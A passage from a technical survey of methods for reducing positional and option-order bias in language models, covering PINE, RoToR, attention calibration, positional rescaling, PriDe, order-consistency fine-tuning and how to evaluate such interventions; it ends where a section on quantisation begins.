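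### How PINE works

PINE (position-invariant inference) is Wang and colleagues' method for removing the effect of segment order from a trained model without training it further. The user first marks which parts of the prompt are interchangeable, such as retrieved documents or two answers that a judge has to compare. In every head of every layer, PINE then does the following:

1. It lets the segments attend to each other in both directions. Within a segment, a token still sees only itself and earlier tokens.
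2. It scores how important each segment is to the one doing the attending, using queries and keys that RoPE has not yet rotated.
3. It numbers the positions as if the attending segment came last, with the most important other segment just before it and the least important one first.
4. It computes attention as usual with these position numbers.

The importance of segment $B$ to segment $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(A,B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

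where $|B|$ is the number of tokens in $B$. When Wang and colleagues left out the division by $|B|$, the model favoured long segments instead of well-placed ones.

Suppose the prompt contains documents P, Q and R, and P's scores are 0.02 for Q and 0.05 for R. When P's tokens attend to the others, they use position numbers that correspond to the order Q, R, P, though the text stays in its original order. Q's tokens might use P, R, Q. The question after the documents isn't part of any segment, so the method ranks all three documents separately for each of the question's tokens, using that token's scores.

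Swapping documents leaves the output unchanged because each layer produces the same vectors for both prompt orders. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its token, so the order makes no difference. If the vectors entering a layer are the same for both orders, then so are the queries, keys and values, and therefore the importance scores and position numbers. Attention then gives the same result, and because the MLP works on each vector separately, the layer's output is also the same. This holds for each layer in turn, up to the logits.

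Both changes are necessary. The new mask alone would leave each document with a position number based on its place in the prompt. If only the position numbers changed, later documents could still attend to earlier ones, but not the reverse.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers moving whole segments. If the labels A and B stay in place while the texts beside them swap, the segments have changed, so the model's prior preference for a label can still affect the answer.

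It also assumes that no two importance scores are equal. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out that attention values computed without RoPE fall in a very narrow range, and that different values can round to the same value in the 16-bit format bfloat16. If the code breaks a tie by prompt order, the output can depend on that order again.

Invariance also doesn't guarantee that a model is free of positional bias. Sorting the options alphabetically before every prompt would make an ordinary model's answer independent of the order in which a user typed them, but the model would still favour whichever option landed in its preferred position. PINE assigns positions on a better basis, the model's own estimate of relevance, but that estimate can be wrong.

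### PINE's results

Wang and colleagues tested PINE as a judge on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two answers. They put its gain on the reasoning questions at 8 to 10 percentage points. The table gives percentage accuracy on those questions, and the midpoint is the average of the first two columns.

| Model | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Midpoint | Shuffled | PINE |
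|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
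| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

PINE gained between 0.8 and 11.7 points over the shuffled test, and only four of the nine gains fall between 8 and 10. Shuffling puts the correct answer first about half the time, so the shuffled score should be close to the midpoint of the two fixed-order scores. For four models, it is lower than both, which suggests that something besides order differed between the runs.

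Measured against the midpoint, the average gain drops from 7.1 points to about 3.5, and Qwen1.5-72B loses 6.9 points. PINE probably helps most of these models on reasoning questions, but by less than the headline figure. On the full benchmark, scores with PINE ranged from 1.1 points below the shuffled test to 5.1 points above it.

An alternative is to run the judge on each pair in both orders and combine the results. On reasoning questions, this scored 69.0% for Llama-3-8B and 58.2% for Qwen1.5-7B, 4 to 5 points below PINE. On the full benchmark, it came within a point of PINE for both models. PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run on pairs, roughly the same time as running the judge twice, but running it twice doesn't require access to the model's internals.

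For retrieval, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B 10 or 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. They suspect that the importance scores become less reliable as documents are added. PINE's benefit here is protection from the worst positions for the answer. Keeping the prompt's own position numbers and changing only the mask lowered the score by 0.3 points on average, and by 1.5 with 20 documents, so the mask appears to matter more for accuracy than the position numbers do. Giving the most important documents the most distant positions did worse.

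With 20 documents, PINE took about eight times as long as ordinary inference, though its code was not optimised. It needed little extra memory. The benefit was larger on a set of mathematics problems whose conditions can appear in any order, where accuracy rose by 12.6 points for Qwen1.5-7B and 5.3 points for Qwen1.5-110B.

### Simpler ways to make attention ignore order

RoToR keeps PINE's two-way attention but sorts the segments only once, for example alphabetically. If the sorted order is P, Q, R, then P's tokens use the order Q, R, P, and Q's tokens use R, P, Q. Each segment still comes last in the order its own tokens use, and the tokens after the documents always use P, Q, R. RoToR therefore doesn't need importance scores, which avoids ties between scores and most of PINE's extra computation. Yoon and colleagues report that alphabetical sorting was enough to beat PINE. However, it brings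 back the problem with alphabetical order, because the same document is always nearest to the question, whether or not it is relevant.

Another option is to block attention between segments. Each segment attends only to the shared text before it and to its own earlier tokens, and all segments start at the same position number. Wang and colleagues found that this worked badly for judging. With this kind of mask, Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning questions, compared with 73.4% with PINE.

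It works much better in decision models, which take a question and a set of options and return a probability for each option in one pass. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) call the approach tree attention in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, where they compare it with seven other methods on a decision model built from Qwen3-1.7B. Adding tree attention to the finished model removed its sensitivity to order but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. A model trained with tree attention from the start matched the original's average accuracy.

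The difference may come from the task. A decision model can often score an option by how well it fits the question, but a judge has to compare two answers. If the answers can't attend to each other, the judge can compare them only in the last few tokens.

Training on reshuffled options had little effect in the same comparison. The original model's training data already had the correct option in each position equally often, but the model's answers evidently still depended on the order of the options.

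Liu, Go and colleagues also tested ten existing decision models and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order tried. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this lowered the models' accuracy by 13.5% to 64.2% relative to their average. OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. Some of that increase comes from the measure, since they tried as many orders as there were options, which gave the model 151 chances to make a mistake instead of 4.

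*Set-LLM* (2025) shows how to build the same property into a general language model by combining a mask and position numbers designed for sets. It proves that reordering a set's elements only reorders the corresponding vectors. When the prompt contains no set, the model works like an ordinary one with a prefix mask.

### Subtracting the positional part of attention

Attention calibration leaves the order of the documents alone and corrects how much attention each one gets. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, assume that the attention to a document is the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends on its position $k$:

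$$\mathrm{Attn}(\text{doc}, k) = \mathrm{rel}(\text{doc}) + \mathrm{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the average attention per token of the document. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position and record the attention it gets. Its relevance is constant, so any differences must come from position. Subtracting the dummy's attention gives a calibrated score, which they turn into a target share for each document:

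$$r_k = \mathrm{Attn}(\text{doc}_k, k) - \mathrm{Attn}(\text{dummy}, k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{r_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/t}}$$

The temperature $t$ controls how strongly the method favours the highest-scoring documents. The method then rescales the attention to each document's tokens to match that document's share, while keeping the total attention to all the documents unchanged.

The following example uses three documents of equal length. Attention is in units of 0.0001, and $t$ is 0.5 in those units, the value Hsieh and colleagues used.

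| Document | Attention | Dummy in the same place | Difference | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 40% | 18% |
| Middle | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 27% | 60% |
| Last | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 33% | 22% |

The middle document gets the least attention at first. But it exceeds the attention predicted from its position by a wider margin than any other document, so it ends up with the largest share.

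Adding relevance and position is a simplification. If it were exact, two documents compared at the same position would always rank in the same order, whatever that position was. Hsieh and colleagues found that this held for 72% of the cases they checked. A version that multiplies relevance and position fitted about equally well. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026), which studies retrieval from sets of images, drops the assumption of a fixed bias and estimates a separate one for each position of the correct image.

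With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, ranking the documents by calibrated attention put the right one in the top three for 68% of questions, compared with 21% for ordinary attention. Calibration had a smaller effect on the accuracy of answers. The next table shows accuracy with 20 documents before and after calibration. Hsieh and colleagues calibrated only the last 16 of 32 layers because changing earlier layers could make the output unstable.

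| Model and dataset | Answer first | Answer tenth | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, NaturalQuestions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu-2-7B, NaturalQuestions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu-2-7B, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points. The gap between the best and worst positions narrowed in three of the four rows and widened slightly for Vicuna on SynthWiki, where the last position gained more than the middle. Vicuna also lost 5.5 points on NaturalQuestions when the answer came first, which would be expected because the method takes attention away from a favoured position.

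The number of extra runs grows with the number of documents, so the method takes a lot of compute for long lists. Hsieh and colleagues present it mainly as a way to study the bias, and note that a preference for the start and end of a text may be useful when the important material is there.

### Rescaling positions by head or by layer

RoPE tends to weaken attention to distant tokens, so another approach is to make distant tokens look closer. Dividing every position by a factor $r$ changes the product in the attention score to

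$$q_i^\top R_{(j-i)/r}\, k_j$$

With $r = 1.5$, a token 1,500 steps back gets the rotation normally used for a token 1,000 steps back. The order of the tokens doesn't change, but many positions become fractions that never occurred in training.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Found in the Middle*, tested this on Vicuna-7B with 10 documents per question. A factor below 1, which stretches distances, strengthened the model's preference for the end. A factor of 1.5 improved performance when the relevant document was in the middle, while a factor of 2.5 hurt performance when it was at either end.

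| Factor | Answer at start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.5 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| 2.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| 1.2 to 1.8, by head (Ms-PoE) | 65.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 |

Ms-PoE (multi-scale positional encoding) gives each attention head its own scaling factor. For each head, it counts the tokens that get at least three times the average attention from the last token of the prompt. Heads with many such tokens tended to keep attending to the relevant document when it moved, so Ms-PoE changes them least, with factors near 1.2. Heads with few tended to attend only to the start and end, and they get factors up to 1.8.

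Assigning the same factors to heads at random gave an average of 61.7%, slightly below the unchanged model's 62.1% and well below Ms-PoE's 65.3%. This suggests that the choice of heads matters. However, the random assignment was probably tested on a different set of questions, because scores such as 64.5% are impossible with the 500 questions used in the main test.

*Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) argues for varying the scaling factor by layer instead, because a large factor in every layer helps the model use the middle of the context but can make it neglect the end. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a search method called LPES in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*.

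Choosing one of 11 factors for each of 32 layers gives about $2 \times 10^{33}$ combinations. LPES limits the search to factors that lie on a smooth curve from the first layer to the last, defined by four control points, which leaves about $1.5 \times 10^{10}$. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the best curves over several rounds. It scores each curve by accuracy on 200 examples with the answer at the start, middle or end, and gives the end the most weight. The search takes three to four hours on four H100 GPUs.

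On 500 new questions with 20 documents each, LPES raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 63.0% to 66.4% and reduced the gap between positions from 10.8 points to 6.6. With 10 documents, Vicuna's average rose from 59.9% to 63.6% and its gap fell from 15.0 points to 10.4. StableBeluga-7B's gap barely changed. The paper reports an average of 64.5% for that model, but the five scores beside it average 63.8%, only a point above the unedited model.

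The benefit of choosing layers rather than heads is less clear. Lv and colleagues also ran Ms-PoE, which came within 0.3 points of LPES on Vicuna but was about 3 points behind it on Qwen. LPES has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.71 seconds per answer, the same as with no edit. Ms-PoE took 1.03 seconds because it has to examine the heads again for every prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had described Ms-PoE as adding no overhead.

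These comparisons also depend heavily on the set-up. On retrieval with 50 key-value pairs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that Ms-PoE raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 36% to 80%. In Lv and colleagues' tests, Vicuna already scored about 80% without Ms-PoE, which added less than 4 points. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different prompts, so gains from different papers can't be compared directly.

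### Why correcting the bias may not be enough

Attention can also be used to reorder the documents. Attention sorting runs the model, measures how much attention the first generated token gives each document, and rebuilds the prompt with the most-attended document last, usually repeating this several times. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether the repeats are needed only because position distorts the attention scores. If so, correcting the scores should make one sort as good as five.

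They estimated the distortion from each prompt itself. Nearly all the documents are irrelevant, so they removed the few with the most attention and used the rest to see how attention varies with position. They averaged the remaining documents' attention in bins along the prompt, drew a curve through the averages, and either subtracted the curve from the scores or divided the scores by it.

The test used prompts of about 28,000 tokens with around 166 documents, one of which contained the answer. Each figure is the average percentage accuracy on 600 examples.

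| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort, corrected | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The correction made no difference on the first model because a single ordinary sort already put the right document at position 164.9 on average, almost at the end, which left almost nothing to correct. On the second model, which strongly favours recent text, the correction added 8.7 points, or 37% of the difference between one sort and five.

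Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does more than correct bias. They suggest it may improve the context in which the model computes attention, or average out noise, but they measured neither effect. Another possibility is that a model with a strong recency bias gives a distant document so little attention that no correction can recover its relevance. Moving the document a little closer would then produce a better measurement on the next pass.

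The study chose the settings for each model on the same examples it used for the final scores. This should have inflated the correction's scores, so its failure to match five sorts is more convincing. But the experiment shows only that this estimate of the bias falls short. A more accurate estimate, such as one made by putting a dummy document in each position, might do better. Putting the right document last by hand for the second model would also show how much accuracy perfect sorting could give. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper. The human authors say they confirmed that the results came from real runs.

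### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Needed in advance | Extra cost per prompt | What happens to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINE | Segment boundaries | About 2 times the running time for pairs, 8 times for 20 documents | Segment order has no effect |
| RoToR | Segment boundaries and a sorting rule | Less than PINE | Segment order has no effect |
| Tree attention | Segment boundaries, and ideally training | Still one pass | Segment order has no effect, and segments can't refer to each other |
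| Attention calibration | Document boundaries and a dummy document | Extra runs in proportion to the number of documents | The model can still use it |
| Ms-PoE | Nothing about the prompt | About 45% more time | The model can still use it, but distances shrink |
| LPES | 200 examples with known answers | None after the search | The model can still use it, but distances shrink |
| Corrected one-pass sorting | Document boundaries | One extra pass to measure attention | The documents move |

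All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so none works through an ordinary hosted service. Users of such a service can still run the prompt with its items in several orders and combine the answers.

Methods that make order irrelevant do the most damage when order matters. With PINE, a model can't tell which of two segments came first unless the text indicates their order. That would be a serious fault for a question about "the third document", for example.

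When order matters to only some of a test's questions, Yoon and colleagues run both the ordinary model and the invariant one, add 0.2 to the ordinary model's confidence, and keep the answer with the higher total. If the ordinary model gives its answer a probability of 0.55 and the invariant one gives a different answer 0.70, they keep the ordinary model's answer, because its total is 0.75. This can help with questions that depend on order, but it no longer guarantees the same answer when the options are reordered, because the ordinary model's answer and confidence can both change.

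Rescaling is less likely to destroy information about order, since the tokens keep their sequence. LPES lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.9 points for Vicuna and 0.2 for StableBeluga. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge with short prompts, so these small losses are weak evidence of whether a model can still order events from a long text correctly.

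## Testing whether an intervention has reduced the bias

Anyone who edits a network to reduce positional bias should compare the result with remedies that don't change the network. These remedies are often easy to apply, and their shortcomings show what a test has to measure.

### Averaging over orders

The most direct remedy is to ask each question in several orders and combine the answers. Suppose the model's log-probability for the letter in slot $r$, when that slot holds option $c$, is

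$$\log p = s_r + v_c - \log Z$$

where $s_r$ is the preference for the slot or its letter, $v_c$ is the support for the option, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a full cyclic set of $K$ orders, each option visits every slot once, so its log-probabilities add up to

$$\sum_r s_r + K v_c - \sum_{\text{orders}} \log Z$$

The first and last terms are the same for every option, so the option with the highest total has the most support, however strong the slot preference is.

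*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) relies on this result to score small models that chose the first-listed letter about 95% of the time, regardless of which answer it stood for. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't change this, so its scoring method adds the log-probabilities over all four rotations of the answer options.

Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms cancels the preference only approximately, because $Z$ changes with the order. A majority vote also ignores how confident the model was each time. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the three rules were about equally accurate, but averaging log-probabilities left the fewest flips in every setting where the model still performed well above chance.

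Some sensitivity to order remains even after averaging over a full cyclic set. Rotating the options again can't reveal it, because this produces the same four orders. Khan and colleagues therefore compared the average over the four cyclic orders with the average over the four reversed ones. At 16 bits, the flip rate fell from 0.42 with single orders to 0.19 with averaging for Qwen3-0.6B, and from 0.28 to 0.15 for Qwen3-1.7B. Averaging also raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points, respectively.

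The remaining flips must come from something other than a fixed slot preference. One possible cause is the influence of neighbouring options. In the cyclic orders of P, Q, R and S, Q comes straight after P in three of the four, so if the model picks Q more often when it follows P, averaging over these orders doesn't remove the advantage. In the reversed set, P comes straight after Q in three of the four.

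A version that takes less compute uses only the original order and its reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Reversal swaps the options at A and D, and those at B and C. If the model's preferences for A, B, C and D are 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, each pair adds up to 0 and the bias cancels. If they are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the pairs add up to 1 and −1, and the model still favours A and D. Ok and colleagues found that about half of a typical model's preference on four-option tests survives reversal.

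### Dividing out the preference with PriDe

Asking every question four times quadruples the compute. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced PriDe, a method that uses all the cyclic orders on only a few questions. From these it estimates the model's label prior, which here includes any preference for the slot. It then runs each remaining question once and divides out the prior.

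PriDe estimates the prior from one question by taking the geometric mean of each letter's probability across the option orders and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In this made-up example, the model gives option P four times as much weight as each other option and also favours the letter A.

| Letter that holds P | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
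| C | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mean | 0.326 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Prior after rescaling | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

P appears under every letter, so its strength cancels out and only the preference for A remains. PriDe averages such priors over all the estimation questions. Suppose the average matches the prior in this example, 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter, and the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on a new question. Dividing by the prior gives 1.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.25, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, so the answer changes from A to B.

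PriDe needs an average of 1.15 passes per question when it uses 5% of four-option questions for estimation. It requires the letter probabilities but no answer key. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't provide these probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers per question.

In tests on 20 models of that period, PriDe reduced the bias and usually raised accuracy slightly, mostly by changing low-confidence answers. A prior estimated on one subject area also worked on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were shuffled and that it should consider them without bias didn't help.

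PriDe applies the same average prior to every question. If a model leans towards A on average but towards D on a particular question, dividing by the average makes the bias on that question worse. This may partly explain why correcting the prior does so little to stop answers flipping.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the reversal method on the same questions, using tests with at least three options. In the table, skew is how unevenly models choose among the letters on questions that flip, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. These two columns show typical percentage changes, and the last two show changes in percentage points.

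| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range (points) | Accuracy | Same wrong option in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and reversal look similar if one measures only how much accuracy depends on the correct option's slot, but PriDe did not reduce the flip rate or make comparisons between models more reliable. In 15.4% of pairs, the more accurate model changed with the order of the options, with or without PriDe. Reversal lowered this to 10.6%.

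With reversal, some answers stop changing with the order of the options because the model settles on a wrong one. The share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. For example, suppose P is correct and a model answers P, Q, Q and Q over four orders. Combining the orders may give Q every time, which removes the flips but lowers accuracy on that question from 25% to 0%.

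In about nine out of ten of the newly settled wrong answers, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other. Combining the orders reveals a mistaken preference that the flips had partly hidden, so these errors aren't evidence that reversal misleads the model. Stopping a flip between two wrong answers can't improve accuracy, and Khan and colleagues found that such flips made up 34% of the flipped pairs for Qwen3-0.6B and 25% for Qwen3-1.7B.

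### Changing how the question is asked

If the letters or the list cause the bias, another option is to ask for the answer without them. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) compared several such strategies with a majority vote over the cyclic orders. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions.

| Strategy | Calls per question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
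|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 59.1 | 74.3 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Cyclic vote | 4 | 61.9 | 75.2 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| Reasoning first | 1 | 65.6 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| Reasoning and cyclic vote | 4 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| Free answer, matched by the model | 2 | 59.4 | 68.5 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| Free answer, matched by text similarity | 1 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Each option scored alone | 4 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 85.9 | 82.5 |

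With free answers, the model replies without seeing the options, and a second step picks the option closest to its reply. When that step uses text similarity, the order of the options can't affect the result, so the flip rate is exactly zero, but accuracy drops by 22 to 40 points. Some replies matched no option and were counted as wrong, but even among those that did match, accuracy was only 45% to 56%.

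Scoring each option alone also removes the effect of option order, and it worked about as well as asking for a direct answer for the two larger commercial models. It worked less well for Qwen and Llama, which often gave several options the same score. It also can't handle "all of the above" properly, because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

The cyclic vote gained 0.3 to 2.8 points here. Claude's gain may not come from removing bias, because the researchers' code couldn't read 35 of the direct answers, compared with 13 failures for the vote. Among readable results, the direct answers were slightly more accurate, at 87.2% against 86.4%.

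Asking for brief reasoning raised accuracy by at least as much as voting did for every model, with one call instead of four. Llama's answers also no longer favoured particular slots, as the standard deviation of its accuracy across slots fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. But its answers changed about as often as before. Its flip rate, counted by questions, was 54.7% without reasoning and 53.3% with it.

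### Training for consistent scores

A developer who can train the model can penalise it for depending on input order, without first finding the components responsible. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, using models that read several documents or responses in one prompt and score each one. Other software then uses the scores, for example to keep every document above a cutoff.

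Their method, order-consistency fine-tuning (OC-SFT), shows the model the same documents in $N$ orders and minimises

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_d\bigl(s_1(d)-y(d)\bigr)^2}_{\text{match the target}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{mean}_d\bigl(s_i(d)-\bar{s}(d)\bigr)^2}_{\text{agree across orders}}$$

Here $s_i(d)$ is document $d$'s score in order $i$, $\bar{s}(d)$ is its average over the orders, and $y(d)$ is a target score from a teacher model, by default the untrained model. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement between orders. They used two orders. If a document scores 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other, its average is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.01.

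The first term is essential because a model could otherwise bring the penalty to zero by giving every document the same score. Models trained without the target did collapse into consistent scores unrelated to relevance.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Ranking quality measures how well the top ten passages are ordered, from 0 to 1. Overlap is the share of kept passages that two orders have in common. The last two columns show how often a new order changed an answer based on the top documents, and how often it changed which responses the model ranked best and worst.

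| Method | Orders per query | Ranking quality | Overlap | Answer changed | Best or worst changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 0.370 | 0.439 | 0.221 | 0.877 |
| Untrained, scores averaged | 10 | 0.465 | 0.707 | 0.157 | 0.636 |
| Trained on one order | 1 | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.177 | 0.869 |
| Trained on shuffled copies | 1 | 0.455 | 0.760 | 0.162 | 0.707 |
| OC-SFT | 1 | 0.459 | 0.835 | 0.125 | 0.661 |

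On two of the three tasks, OC-SFT with one order per query was more stable than the untrained model averaged over ten orders. Much of the improvement came from training on shuffled copies, and the penalty improved stability further. The method reduces the dependence on order but does not remove it, since a new order still changed the best or worst response in 66% of cases.

The three trained models in the table have almost the same ranking quality, but their overlap ranges from 0.656 to 0.835, a difference that a quality score alone would not show. A stability score alone can also mislead, because Frohmann and colleagues tried another training method that achieved much of OC-SFT's improvement in stability but made the answers less accurate.

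### Setting up the test

Testing an internal edit requires at least two sets of questions, one for choosing the components and their settings and another for scoring the result. All reordered versions of a question, and any near-copies, belong in the same set. Otherwise, the edit may score well by fitting quirks of the questions used to choose its settings. Frohmann and colleagues split their queries this way even to set a single number, choosing each cutoff on one half and measuring stability on the other. The edit also must not use the answer key for the scoring questions, though Li and Gao's formula for GPT-2 appears to do so.

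The original and edited models should answer the same questions in the same orders, on the same software and at the same precision. This is easy to get wrong. For their Llama results, Hanna and Feng used one hosted version for direct answers and another for free answers, and they couldn't confirm that the two were equivalent.

The results should include the flip rate, slot skew and accuracy together. The share of questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option in every order shows whether stability came from consistently wrong answers, and the number of unreadable answers shows whether the intervention broke the output format.

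The next step is to compare the edit with controls that alter random components. If the edit switches off eight heads, each control should switch off eight other heads from the same layers with outputs about as large. The sizes should match because removing a large output can change answers even if that output is unrelated to order. Similarly, the layers ATLAS ranked highest were those where its edit had the most attention to remove. For a steering vector, the control is a random direction of the same length.

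One random control isn't enough, because results can vary widely between controls. When Khan and colleagues twice added random noise of the same strength to Qwen3-0.6B's weights, the slot skew was 0.15 the first time and 0.37 the second. With 20 random controls, an edit that was no better than a random choice would beat all of them only about one time in 21.

The evaluation should also compare the edited model with simpler remedies. A fair table would include the unedited model with a direct answer, with PriDe and with a full cyclic average, along with the number of passes each needs. It should also include the edited model averaged over the same orders. If this does no better than averaging the unedited model, the edit removes no bias that averaging leaves behind, though it may still be worthwhile because it takes less compute than averaging.

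The investigator should then test the same edit, without adjusting it again, on new templates, different numbers of options and new datasets. Wording and examples can change the bias. Li and colleagues, for instance, measured different accuracy ranges with and without worked examples. An edit fitted to the letters A to D may do nothing for E to J. A new dataset can also reverse a result. When models answered freely and then matched their answers to the options, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU fell from 20.3% to 12.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate on the ARC-Challenge science questions rose from 14.2% to 20.0%.

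Finally, the edited model should still predict ordinary text and handle tasks that depend on order. Some useful prompts have answers that should change after a swap, such as "Which company does this question name first?" Others could ask for the third document, the latest instruction or the order of events in a story. Any damage will show only on tasks that the unedited model does well.

### Reading the results

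The results in this table are invented. They describe a four-option test with four cyclic orders, and the flip rate counts pairs of orders.

| Invented result | Flip rate | Slot skew | Accuracy | Same wrong option in every order | Flip rate on a new template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.30 | 0.12 | 65% | 15% | 0.32 |
| Random heads, average of 20 sets | 0.31 | 0.12 | 64% | 15% | 0.33 |
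| Skew falls, flips don't | 0.30 | 0.03 | 65% | 15% | 0.32 |
| Flips fall, accuracy rises | 0.15 | 0.06 | 70% | 18% | 0.17 |
| Flips fall, wrong answers settle | 0.15 | 0.06 | 61% | 27% | 0.17 |
| Skew falls, flips soar | 0.64 | 0.06 | 45% | 3% | 0.65 |
| Flips fall on one template only | 0.15 | 0.06 | 70% | 18% | 0.31 |

If skew falls but reordering the options still flips the answer just as often, the edit has changed which letters the unstable answers land on. For example, those answers might usually have been A before the edit and are now spread over all four letters. The edit could still be useful on a test where the correct option is often in one slot. But PriDe tends to produce the same pattern without changing the network, so the edit would need some other advantage.

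If flips (changes of answer when the options are reordered) fall and accuracy rises, while editing random heads has almost no effect, that is good evidence that the edit has reduced the bias. A small rise in the number of questions the model gets wrong in every order is normal, because some answers that used to flip will settle on the wrong option. If flips fall by the same amount but accuracy drops to 61%, the model has become more consistent mainly by giving the same wrong answer in every order.

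The row in which flips soar needs a closer look, because its skew has halved. Khan and colleagues use a simple model of damage that helps here. It replaces each answer with a random option with probability $r$, chosen to match the loss of accuracy. A fall from 65% to 45%, where guessing would give 25%, makes $r$ equal to 20/40, or 0.5. If $F$ is the original flip rate, the expected new one is

$$(1-r)^2 F + 0.75\,\bigl(1-(1-r)^2\bigr) = 0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.64$$

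The expected skew is half the original, or 0.06. Both match the invented row, so random errors alone could explain the lower skew. The formula is only a rough guide, because a real model often repeats the same mistake in several orders, which keeps its flip rate lower.

If the improvement disappears on a new template, the edit probably depends on details of the original prompt, such as its labels or the tokens just before the answer. The edit may still be useful in software that always uses that prompt, but it hasn't reduced the model's bias in general.

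## How quantisation changes positional bias

The experiments described so far mostly used models at 16-bit precision, but many people run copies quantised to 8 bits or fewer per weight. Quantisation changes nearly every weight slightly. It could make a model more sensitive to order, change which slot it favours, or change which heads carry the bias.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

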